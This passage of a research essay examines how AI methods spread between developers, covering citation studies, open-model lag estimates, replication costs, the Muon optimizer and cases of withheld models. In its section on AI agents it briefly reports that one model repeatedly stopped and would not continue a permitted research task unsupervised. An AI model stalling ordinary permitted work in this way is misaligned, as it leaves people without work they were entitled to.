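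They also traced methods between countries. When a paper from one country cited a method from another, they counted the citation as 1 if it was in the experiments section and as a half if it was in the methodology section. The flow of methods from China to the United States was the fourth largest between any two countries from 2015 to 2019, whereas Chinese methods had spread little from 2005 to 2009. These are totals, so they also rise when a country publishes more.

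This study is the best of the three for measuring use, but it can only track ideas that have names. People learned from R1 that long training with simple rewards is enough, and a search for "GRPO" would miss the groups that did this with PPO. GPT-3's main lesson, to make the model bigger, would be just as hard to trace.

None of the three studies measures spread from the time an idea's importance was recognized. GRPO would therefore count as a slow idea because it drew little attention in its first year, even though it became standard within months of R1's release.

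### How Epoch AI measures the lag

Capability lags are based on what models can do, so they avoid the problem with citations. The best-known estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress. It combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The index is based on item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. In a common version, a model's expected score on a test is

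1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Fitting all the results together gives every model a value of C, so researchers can compare two models that never took the same test.

Two measures compare the best open models with the best closed ones. The gap in points is the difference between their scores on the same date. The lag in months is how long ago the best closed models reached the level the best open models are at now.

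In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023, with a gap of about seven points. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found a lag of four months and a gap of eight points since January 2026, which they describe as slightly larger than before. The point gaps are hard to compare because Epoch has revised its scores. In 2025 it described seven points as similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in its 2026 table those models are less than three points apart.

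The 2026 table allows a rough check on the four months. Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot, scored 148.2 when it came out on 27 January 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 on 7 August 2025, so Kimi K2.5 was at least 173 days behind, or nearly six months. Its successor, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6 on 20 April 2026 and was at least 153 days behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 153.5.

The eight-point gap also suggests a lag longer than four months. Edwards and Emberson compare it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch must therefore treat near matches or uncertain scores differently in its average than a simple comparison of the published numbers would, and four months looks like the low end of what its data support.

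Small errors in a score can also change the lag a great deal. If Kimi K2.5's true score were one point lower, o3 would have matched it in April 2025, and the lag would be more than nine months. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.5 is 145.1 to 154.6. A change in the average from three months to four is therefore weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

### Other estimates

Estimates of the lag based on other tests mostly fall between three and seven months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of difficult tests. In its data from 17 June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. No open model had reached that score, so the lag behind Claude Fable 5 could not yet be measured.

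In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that open models lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a 2026 test in which models answer questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

Individual lags can be much longer than the averages. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that the open model Llama-3-405B took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning problems.

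| Estimate | Test | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Edwards and Emberson | ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture photographs | 2026 | About 7 months |
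| *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* | WeirdML | Llama-3-405B and GPT-4 | More than a year |

### What a lag contains

To match a rival's model, a developer has to learn or work out the methods, gather data and computing power, train the model, test it and release it. The lag is the time the developer needs after the rival's release to finish whatever it has not already done. Suppose it takes one month to understand a new method, two to prepare the data and secure the chips, two to train and one to test, with no overlap. The lag is then six months, even though the idea reached the developer and was understood within one month. Preparing the data and chips in advance would shorten the lag to four months without making the idea spread any faster.

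OpenAI's own releases show how large the lag can be even when no idea has to spread. On 5 August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that scores 140.8 on Epoch's index. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scores 150.0. OpenAI's closed o3-mini, released on 31 January, scored 141.6, so by Epoch's scores the company's open model was at least six months behind its closed ones. OpenAI already knew its own methods, but it chose to release an open model that, by Epoch's estimates, used far less computing than GPT-5. Such choices add to the lag of open models, as does ignorance of the methods behind closed ones.

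The measured lag also depends on which date is used as the start. Epoch's table lists o3's publication date as 20 December 2024 and its release date as 16 April 2025, a gap of 117 days, which is almost as long as the average lag. Rivals knew in December that such results were possible and could begin work then, even though they couldn't use the model until April.

The measured lag can also understate how long ideas take to spread. An open developer can distill a closed model, or tune its own model to the kinds of questions in well-known tests, which raises the score more than the capability. Either would shorten the measured lag even if no idea had spread.

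Open models may lag further on the furniture test because their developers tune them to popular tests, and few are likely to have prepared for IKEA furniture. A simpler possible explanation is that open models are relatively weak at interpreting images. We can't distinguish between these explanations with only one test.

If an open model matches a closed one, and that performance requires a certain method, the open developer had the method by the time of release. The lag is then an upper limit on how long the method took to reach that developer. But the second condition fails if distillation or more spending on computing can substitute for the method. The limit also applies only to the developer that caught up, which since January 2026 has usually been one of a few well-funded Chinese companies.

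### Where citations and lags disagree

Ideas spread slowly when measured by citations. Even in recent years, papers that reached 25 citations took an average of about 700 days (23 months) to do so, while the best open models were three to seven months behind the best model in the world. Part of the difference is that researchers who adopt a method must run experiments, write them up and publish before a citation appears. The papers and the models also come from different groups of people. Citation averages include many modest ideas that no one was in a hurry to copy, while the open-model lag reflects a handful of companies racing to match the best model.

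Citation times fell for years, but the open-model lag has held steady or lengthened slightly since 2023. Developers could learn about methods faster and still need just as long to train and release a model. They may also be learning less from papers, if leading companies now keep their best methods secret.

The choice of measure matters most for secret methods. OpenAI published no method for o1, so a citation study could not track its spread, but the lag on o1-level performance was easy to measure once DeepSeek released R1. Conversely, an idea that only makes training cheaper may receive thousands of citations without changing which model is ahead.

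The averages in both kinds of study are poor guides for a government that acts when a method's importance becomes plain. Most of the 700 days may pass before anyone recognizes the method, and the open-model lag includes months of training after a rival has understood it. The lag is more useful for predicting when a capability will be available to download. If the recent pattern holds, a government has three to seven months after a closed model's release to act before anyone can download a model that matches it, and less if officials take time to notice the release.

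## What a group needs besides the idea

A developer that fully understands a rival's method still has to pay for computing power, gather data and find people who can keep a large training run going. The cost depends on the method and on the size of the model the developer wants.

### The cost of building GPT-3 and of copying it

The best-documented costs are for GPT-3 and the models built to imitate it, and they reflect the prices and skills of 2020 to 2022. Rethink Priorities compared GPT-3 with OPT-175B, the copy Meta published two years later. The ranges are 90% intervals.

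| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including tests and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

The totals in the second row are rough because they rest on Ben Cottier's assumption that a project spends two to five times as much on computing as its final run costs. He based that assumption on intuition and one expert's opinion.

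Meta's final training run cost about a seventh as much as OpenAI's, mainly because chips had improved. The NVIDIA chips Meta used were up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's and cost about the same to rent. Meta could also build on NVIDIA's Megatron-LM code. Cottier argues in *Drivers of large language model diffusion* that this code reduced the skill a team needed but not most of the computing cost. Most of the 23 months between the two publications passed before Meta began building the model, a project that took less than three months.

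Cottier estimated that computing for an average project of this kind cost 16 times as much as salaries (90% interval 3 to 81). He estimated salaries at $1.7 million, excluding benefits and recruiting, and the raw training data at $660,000.

Skilled people can make a computing budget go further. Repeating GPT-3's 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations at Google Cloud's list price in 2022, with no waste at all, would have cost about $820,000. Cottier's model adjusts this figure for the group's circumstances:

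budget = $820,000 × K × D / U

K is the project's total computing divided by the computing used in the final run, D is the fraction of the list price that the group pays, and U is the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that the group achieves. The values below are his, and the budgets are calculated from the formula.

| Group | U | K | D | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory with its own chips | 0.5 | 2 | 0.30 | $1.0 million |
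| Start-up with experienced engineers and a long lease | 0.4 | 4 | 0.35 | $2.9 million |
| Four people with two years' experience between them | 0.3 | 5 | 0.63 | $8.6 million |

His summary for Rethink Priorities gives rounder and more cautious figures. With about $2 million, only the top three to seven laboratories could have copied GPT-3, whereas the team of four could have done it with about $10 million. With a leading laboratory's efficiency but rented chips, that team would have needed $2.1 million. In this model, skill therefore reduced the cost by roughly a factor of four. Cottier was 70% confident in the model's broad implications, and he acknowledged that efficiency does not rise in a straight line with experience.

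### Ideas from small experiments

Inventing a method can take far less computation than using it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, whose base model DeepSeek trained further to make R1. For each innovation, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper and worked out the combined speed of the chips. Inventing the transformer took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations on one machine with eight chips. GPT-3's final training run took nearly 8,000 times as many.

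Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on computing. About half needed no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half could have been developed on eight of NVIDIA's H100 chips, the number in a single server. In his data, 18 of the 36 innovations took fewer than 10<sup>21</sup> operations. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow the discovery of better methods dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival states. This is a problem for proposals that rely on monitoring computing power.

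However, the two halves only partly overlap. ZeRO, a way of dividing a training run's memory between chips, took almost no operations to test but needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s. Six innovations in Barnett's table used fewer than 10<sup>21</sup> operations but more hardware than eight H100s provide. If a government had imposed both caps, only 11 or 12 of the 36 innovations would have met both limits.

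The innovations that needed little compute are also mostly old. Among those that took more than a negligible amount, the number of operations needed grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. All eight innovations from 2024 took more than 10<sup>21</sup> operations, and seven of them took more than 6 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Barnett calculates that if the trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would need about 10<sup>24</sup> operations and hardware equal to 1,000 H100s.

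Papers rarely describe failed experiments, so the researchers must have used more computing than Barnett could count. But researchers working under a cap on computing would take more care not to waste it. He also left out post-training, which includes the idea behind R1, and the unpublished methods of closed laboratories. Most importantly, he counted only the computing used for the paper that introduced each idea. Showing that an idea still works in a large model often takes far more computing, and other groups may do that work years later.

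### Gains that appear only at large scale

A small experiment may also show little of an idea's eventual value. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared methods by their compute-equivalent gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. A new method that matches the old one's performance with a tenth of the operations has a gain of 10. An earlier statistical study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated a total gain of about 20,000 in language models over roughly a decade.

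Gundlach and colleagues first tried to reproduce this gain in small models by removing modern features from a transformer, one or several at a time. Most features improved it by less than a factor of 2. They also compared the complete modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading kind of language network before the transformer, and found a gain of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of the improvements overlapped.

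They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million weights, and fitted a curve to the results:

avoidable error = A × C<sup>−α</sup>

C is the number of training operations, and a larger α means extra computing helps more. The fitted α is 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. The transformer's gain therefore grows in proportion to C<sup>0.28</sup>, because 1 − 0.067/0.093 is 0.28. With the fitted values, the gain is about 7 when the LSTM uses 10<sup>16</sup> operations, 49 at 10<sup>19</sup> and 340 at 10<sup>22</sup>.

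At the typical training budget of a notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of about 3,360:

- Moving from the LSTM to an early transformer contributes a factor of 352.
- Dividing the budget better between model size and training text contributes 3.7. This was the lesson of the scaling laws that DeepMind published in 2022.
- Everything else they considered contributes 2.6.

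The first two grow with scale and, measured logarithmically, make up 88% of the total. The transformer alone makes up 72%, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* put its share at about 20%. DeepMind's correction would have been particularly hard for a small group to find. OpenAI's rule for dividing the budget worked nearly as well as DeepMind's at the sizes OpenAI tested in 2020, and the difference became large only in much bigger models.

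These totals are extrapolations from tiny models to budgets tens of thousands of times larger. If the true difference between the two values of α were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have spent years learning to tune transformers and much less time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But the gain did grow in the models Gundlach and colleagues trained, from 7.9 at one level of performance to 29 at a better one.

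Barnett's findings are compatible with this. He counts the transformer the same as a minor change to one layer, and both studies fit the view that the transformer took few resources to invent. A university group using the published code could gain perhaps a factor of ten, while a company that trained very large models would eventually gain a factor of hundreds. The company would also be more likely to notice the idea's value, and it could keep that knowledge secret.

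### Muon, from a 25-minute run to a trillion weights

Muon is a recent method whose path into large models we can date fairly closely. It is an optimizer, the part of a training program that decides how to change the weights after each batch of examples. Until recently nearly all developers used one called AdamW, which treats every weight separately. Muon treats the weights between two layers as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and updates the grid as a whole:

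1. Keep a running total M of the changes that recent batches called for, with older batches counting less.
2. Split M into its separate directions of change and make them all equally strong. In symbols, M = UΣV<sup>T</sup> becomes O = UV<sup>T</sup>.
3. Move the weights a small step against O.

Suppose M contains one direction with strength 10 and another with strength 0.1. An update proportional to M would move the weights 100 times as far in the first direction as in the second, while Muon moves them equally far in both. Calculating O exactly is slow, so Muon approximates it by scaling M down to a matrix X and then replacing X five times with

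3.4445X − 4.7750(XX<sup>T</sup>)X + 2.0315(XX<sup>T</sup>)<sup>2</sup>X

This needs only matrix multiplication, which AI chips do very quickly. The code for the whole approximation takes fewer than 20 lines.

Keller Jordan and several collaborators developed Muon for a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s, the same amount of hardware that Barnett used as a cap. The record table in *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, dates Muon's first record to 4 October 2024, when it cut the best time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. In *Muon optimizer*, the page where he shared the code, Jordan claimed that Muon adds under 3% to training time and improves sample efficiency by over 30%, which would let a model reach the same result with at least 23% less data.

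Few developers could be sure that this would carry over to large models. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, describe what Moonshot had to change:

- Muon's advantage shrank in longer runs on bigger models, because some weights kept growing until the chips' number format could no longer represent them accurately. Moonshot added weight decay, a standard feature of AdamW that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It checked this by training models with 800 million weights on 100 billion tokens.
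- The size of Muon's updates depended on the shape of the matrix. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical change to a weight is √(1/max(A, B)), which is 0.031 for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix but 0.008 for a 4,096 × 16,384 one. Moonshot multiplied each update by 0.2√max(A, B), which makes the typical change 0.2 for every shape. This is close to AdamW's, so a developer can keep the settings it has already tuned for AdamW.
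- AdamW lets each chip update its own share of a matrix, but Muon needs the whole matrix at once. Moonshot wrote a version that gathers the pieces, calculates the full update and then keeps only the part each chip needs.

With these changes, Liu and colleagues estimated that Muon needed about 52% as much computation as AdamW. Moonshot released the distributed code along with Moonlight, a model that has 16 billion weights and uses 3 billion of them for each token.

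Moonshot reported another problem in scaling up to Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. In a medium-sized test model, some of the transformer's attention scores rose above 1,000, which risked destabilising training. Moonshot added a rule that scales down the weights responsible whenever a score exceeds 100, and then trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in error.

| Milestone | Date | Days since first record | Training operations |
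|---|---|---|---|
| First speed record | 4 October 2024 | 0 | At most about 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Moonlight | 24 February 2025 | 143 | About 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Kimi K2 | 11 July 2025 | 280 | About 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

The operation counts for Moonlight and K2 come from a standard approximation, six times the number of weights in use times the number of tokens. Anyone could install Muon in minutes, so obtaining the idea took very little of the nine months. In the first 143 days Moonshot noticed Muon, found the fixes, wrote the distributed version and trained Moonlight, but it has not said how long each part took. The next 137 days included the work on attention scores, as well as the work of building a new flagship model, which Moonshot would have had to do with any optimizer.

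Once Moonshot had published its fixes, others could copy them directly. Zhipu released GLM 4.5 on 28 July 2025, about five months after the Moonlight paper. The blogger varunneal names it alongside K2 as an early large model trained with Muon. According to *MeqMuon* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 uses Moonshot's scaling rule with 0.18 instead of 0.2. Microsoft used Muon for a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and NVIDIA has added Muon support to the software that many large developers use.

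Researchers still disagree about how much Muon helps. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW as carefully as its rivals and found that Muon and similar optimizers were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models with under 500 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Moonshot's 52% implies a speedup of nearly two times. Poor tuning of the older method can exaggerate a gain. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examined a variant of Muon that changes the weight decay during training, and found that about 90% of its advantage in the smallest models disappeared once the researchers tuned ordinary Muon equally well. The surviving share rose to 21% in the largest models tested, but these still used only 15 million weights at a time.

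Training Kimi K2 a second time with AdamW would show whether Muon halved the cost of training that model, but it would be enormously expensive. Several leading developers have adopted Muon, which suggests that they found it worthwhile in their own tests, but not that it halves their costs. A smaller group has to trust their judgement or pay for its own comparison.

### Skill that papers do not convey

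Moonshot's paper turned some hard-won experience into instructions. But much of what a team learns in a large training run never reaches a paper, such as how to recognise a failing chip or when to restart from an earlier copy of the model. Meta was unusually open about these lessons. With OPT-175B, Susan Zhang, Stephen Roller and colleagues (2022) released code and a logbook of the team's infrastructure problems.

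EleutherAI's history suggests how much such experience helps. The group used about a third of its computing for GPT-NeoX-20B on preliminary work, whereas a researcher at a company told Cottier that a team learning from scratch might use ten times as much on preparation as on the final run. Stella Biderman, one of the project's leading contributors, attributed this to the group's practice on smaller models, and thought it had probably been a bit lucky too.

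Cottier also tried to estimate how many organisations a lack of skill was holding back. After DeepMind's scaling laws cut the cost of matching GPT-3 to about $1 million on rented chips, he guessed that roughly 100 more organisations would build such a model by August 2024 if money were the only obstacle. He lowered this to 20 to account for the shortage of skilled people. Both guesses were intuitive, and nobody seems to have checked them since.

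People who change employers take this kind of knowledge with them. Geoffrey Irving joined DeepMind from OpenAI in October 2019, shortly before DeepMind began scaling up its language models. Biderman later contributed to BLOOM. In 2021 several of the researchers behind GPT-3 and OpenAI's scaling laws left to found Anthropic, which had a model with 52 billion weights by December. Two of Mistral's three founders had worked on Meta's first Llama model, and the company released a strong small model in September 2023, five months after its founding.

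None of these cases shows how much time the move saved. DeepMind already had plenty of skilled people, and GPT-2 was public before Irving arrived. Founders with famous results also find it easier to raise money for chips. The cases are a skewed sample too, because researchers who changed jobs and produced nothing notable leave no such record. Still, they suggest that even if a company withholds a paper, the knowledge can spread when a few people resign.

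### AI agents as research engineers

AI systems that write and run research code could replace some of this skill. In 2026 the company Prime Intellect set AI agents to work on the same speed contest that had produced Muon, and released about 10,000 logs of their training runs. The agents were very good at searching through optimizers, tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to think of new methods and needed new records set by people to keep improving. Anthropic's Opus repeatedly stopped and would not continue unsupervised, while OpenAI's Codex kept going but could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

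A group that adopts a published method mainly needs the skills the agents did well at. Adding weight decay to Muon, for example, meant combining Muon with a standard part of AdamW. The agents' weakness at inventing methods would matter less to such a group, because it already has the idea. The agents may therefore speed up the adoption of published methods more than the discovery of new ones.

In Cottier's model, better engineering could have cut the small team's bill from $8.6 million to no less than about $2.1 million, because agents do not make chips cheaper to rent. Agents that learn by trial and error also use a lot of computing. Thousands of runs are practical when each takes minutes, but no developer could tune a trillion-weight model that way. The contest provides no evidence on whether agents can keep a run going for weeks on thousands of chips that sometimes fail, the work in which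 experienced engineers have been hardest to replace.

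## What AI developers delayed by withholding methods

A developer that recognizes an idea's importance first can act before its rivals know there is anything to look for. It can withhold the result itself, the recipe, the code or the weights. OpenAI's secrecy about o1's training method held for about four months, which is the closest we have to a direct measurement of the delay that withholding causes. The five cases below need more guesswork, because nobody can observe when outsiders would have caught up if the developer had published everything immediately.

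| Case | What the developer withheld | What outsiders already had | Best guess at the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Larger models' weights, training code | The paper, the smallest model, the transformer | 6 months for people who wanted to download the full model, little for groups able to train one |
| GPT-3, 2020 | News and recipe, for about 4 months | GPT-2 and, from January 2020, the scaling laws | 0 to 4 months |
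| Gopher, 2021 | News and recipe, for about 9 months | The GPT-3 paper and NVIDIA's software | Well under 9 months |
| GPT-4, 2023 | News for 7 months, then recipe and weights indefinitely | GPT-3's recipe and the scaling laws | Unknown, probably months |
| AlphaFold 3, 2024 | Code and weights, for 6 months | The paper and AlphaFold 2 | 4 months for academics, longer for companies |

### GPT-2's staged release

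OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It published a paper about the model but released only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. By then journalists were making fun of the secrecy, in headlines such as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

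OpenAI withheld weights rather than ideas because it thought the weights were harder to recreate. According to Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*, the company assumed that its papers contained no truly new insights, whereas training a large model was expensive. The policy therefore did little to stop groups with money and skill. In August 2019 OpenAI reported speaking with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had by then trained a similar model with 8.3 billion weights. None of these groups had released a full-sized copy. The weights stayed scarce because several organisations, including Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, also chose to withhold weights.

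Two students' projects show what the paper left out. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who later co-founded EleutherAI, trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for about a week on at least as much hardware as OpenAI had used. He planned to publish it, but Leahy (2019) announced on 13 June that he had changed his mind. OpenAI helped him test the model, and it turned out to be far worse than GPT-2. The test measured perplexity:

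perplexity = e<sup>−(average of ln p)</sup>

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing between 20 equally likely words. In *Addendum*, Leahy gives the scores on three collections of text as 43.8, 109.5 and 202.3, against 18.7, 8.6 and 36.5 for GPT-2. He blamed differences in training settings, some of which OpenAI had not disclosed, and thought they would be easy to fix.

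The second project succeeded. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) describes how two master's students at Brown University, with no experience of language modelling, built a full-sized copy of GPT-2. They started from the code for Grover, a similar model by the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and kept most of its settings. They rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The computing would have cost about $50,000, but Google provided it. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most datasets, and they published the weights in late August, about eleven weeks before OpenAI did.

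People who wanted to download a full-sized model therefore waited about six months instead of the nine that OpenAI had arranged. They would have waited even less if any of the other groups had published. The secrecy ended partly because it prompted the Brown students to build their copy, which they would have had little reason to do if OpenAI had published in full in February.

The last stage of GPT-2's release probably held back little. In a survey that OpenAI cited when it released the full model, people gave that model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, so we can't tell whether the earlier stages prevented any. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that obscurity no longer worked, because motivated groups could replicate the results anyway.

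A staged release can also end much sooner than its developer intends. In 2022 Stability AI, which helped develop the image generator Stable Diffusion, let people use it online before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days.

### The delayed GPT-3 and Gopher papers

Some researchers who worried about AI risk considered the paper on OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, more dangerous than the model's weights, because it showed everyone how much they could gain by making models bigger. Shevlane reports that OpenAI staff discussed this concern beforehand and held back the paper as well, for several months.

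In a summary for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier estimates that OpenAI delayed publishing GPT-3 by four months and that DeepMind delayed publishing Gopher, its larger model, by nine. He measures each delay from when the paper could have been ready if the researchers had hurried. He guesses, with little confidence, that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019 and needed three months to test it and write the paper, which it published in late May 2020. DeepMind published Gopher a year after training it, and he again allows three months for the writing.

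Cottier thinks both delays probably slowed other developers significantly, citing GPT-3's influence once it was public and the Gopher paper's lessons about training large models. He does not estimate the slowdown, but the delays of four and nine months are upper limits for anyone who learned only from the papers, and the true figures are likely lower.

OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020, just as Cottier estimates the delay in publishing GPT-3 began, so an attentive rival had the main insight for nearly the whole delay. DeepMind was already scaling up its models, and most other people took notice only after the demonstrations that July. If OpenAI had published the GPT-3 paper in January, it might have drawn as little attention as it did when it first came out in May.

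DeepMind is less likely to have caused a long delay by withholding Gopher. It could have published in about March 2021, ten months after the GPT-3 paper and only two months before Naver's HyperClova. In the meantime, other developers went without some useful details and didn't know that DeepMind had overtaken OpenAI. Either piece of information might have helped a team still deciding what to build, but few teams still doubted that large models were worth building.

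A developer that withholds its methods also risks another group publishing first and taking the credit. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that waiting to publish the GPT-3 paper had been nerve-racking for this reason. This risk limits how long a developer will hold back a result it intends to publish.

### GPT-4 without a recipe

OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023 but left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. It gave competition and safety as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason. According to the report, OpenAI had finished training the model in August 2022. It announced the model seven months later, having spent much of that time on testing.

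The GPT-4 report did confirm that OpenAI had accurately predicted some of the model's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing. This showed rivals that spending more on computing would still improve models predictably. Rivals also had GPT-3's published training method, DeepMind's improved scaling laws and OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions. In July 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published what it said were leaked details of GPT-4's design, which OpenAI has never confirmed.

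In December 2023 and March 2024, nine and twelve months after GPT-4's release, Google and Anthropic announced models that they claimed matched or beat it. Meta released a comparable open model, Llama 3.1, in July 2024. Even if OpenAI had published GPT-4's training methods in full, these companies would have needed time to buy chips and to train and test their models. DeepMind needed seven months to produce a better model than GPT-3, whose methods were public. OpenAI's withholding of GPT-4's methods might therefore account for a few months of the intervals.

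### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 is a better test, because DeepMind described the method in detail but withheld the code and weights. The model predicts the three-dimensional shapes that proteins form together with other molecules, including DNA and potential drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues) introduced it in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. DeepMind instead offered a website where scientists could run predictions, but not with potential drugs of their own choosing.

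Biologists objected at once. Roland Dunbrack, one of the paper's reviewers, had repeatedly asked for the code and never received it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). The trade magazine GEN reported that more than 1,000 scientists signed a protest letter. Within days DeepMind promised to release the model in six months.

DeepMind's motive seems to have been mainly commercial. According to a *Nature* news story reposted by Human Progress, the company had presented the website as a balance between access and commercial interests, since its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief appeared to suggest that biosecurity was also a reason, but according to a critical commentary published by ASBMB, a society of biochemists, DeepMind had never explicitly said that it was.

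DeepMind released the AlphaFold 3 code on 11 November 2024, 187 days after the paper. By then, other groups had built their own versions. Goddard (2024) told colleagues in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* that the code was for non-commercial use only and that approval to download the weights took two or three days.

| Model | Developer | Released | Time after the paper | Accuracy compared with AlphaFold 3 |
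|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | August 2024 | Under 4 months | Comparable for common small molecules, by Baidu's account |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | September 2024 | 4 months | Equal for small molecules in the developer's test, worse for immune proteins |
| Boltz-1 | MIT researchers | November 2024 | 6 months | Worse for immune proteins |
| Boltz-2 | MIT researchers | June 2025 | 13 months | Slightly worse |
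| Protenix-v1 | ByteDance | February 2026 | 21 months | Better, by ByteDance's account |

Independent comparisons have been less favourable to AlphaFold 3's rivals than the developers' own. Chai Discovery reported that Chai-1 placed a small molecule correctly in 77% of test cases, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. But *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* tested the models on antibodies and T-cell receptors, the proteins the immune system uses to recognise its targets, and found that AlphaFold 3 generally beat both Chai-1 and Boltz-1 when each model generated 100 structures per case. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* found that Boltz-2 performed better than Boltz-1 and slightly worse than AlphaFold 3. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reports ByteDance's claim that Protenix-v1 is the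 first open model to outperform AlphaFold 3 with the same training cutoff, model size and computing budget for predictions.

How much the withholding mattered depended on what a scientist wanted to predict. For complexes made only of proteins, it may have mattered very little. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) analysed a competition in which groups predict structures that are not yet public. AlphaFold 3 did slightly better than AlphaFold 2 on protein complexes, but the difference disappeared when researchers had AlphaFold 2 generate a very large number of candidates. AlphaFold 3 had a wide lead on small molecules. *Beyond rigid docking* reports that RoseTTAFold All-Atom, the best-known open alternative in May 2024, placed them correctly in 42% of cases.

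Academics who needed predictions of that second kind therefore had to wait about four months for the first copies. Drug companies had to wait longer because DeepMind's licence still excludes commercial use. They waited at least six months for an open copy they could use freely, and perhaps 21 months for one as accurate.

DeepMind released the weights of its earlier model, AlphaFold 2, in 2021, along with the code for running it but not for training it. Groups that wanted to train their own version had to write the missing code. *Protein Structure Prediction until CASP15* (2022) dates the first such copies, OpenFold and UniFold, to roughly a year later. Baidu's team described another in *HelixFold* (2022), trained from scratch to about the same accuracy. DeepMind withheld far more for AlphaFold 3, yet the first copies came three times as fast. The later teams could build on the earlier copies,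 and they had a stronger motive because most biologists could use AlphaFold 2 as released, while anyone who wanted unrestricted use of AlphaFold 3 needed somebody to rebuild it.

### What the laboratories publish now

In late 2022 Rethink Priorities was 70% confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less about language models than they had over the previous three years. That forecast has held up well. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher interviewed could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today.

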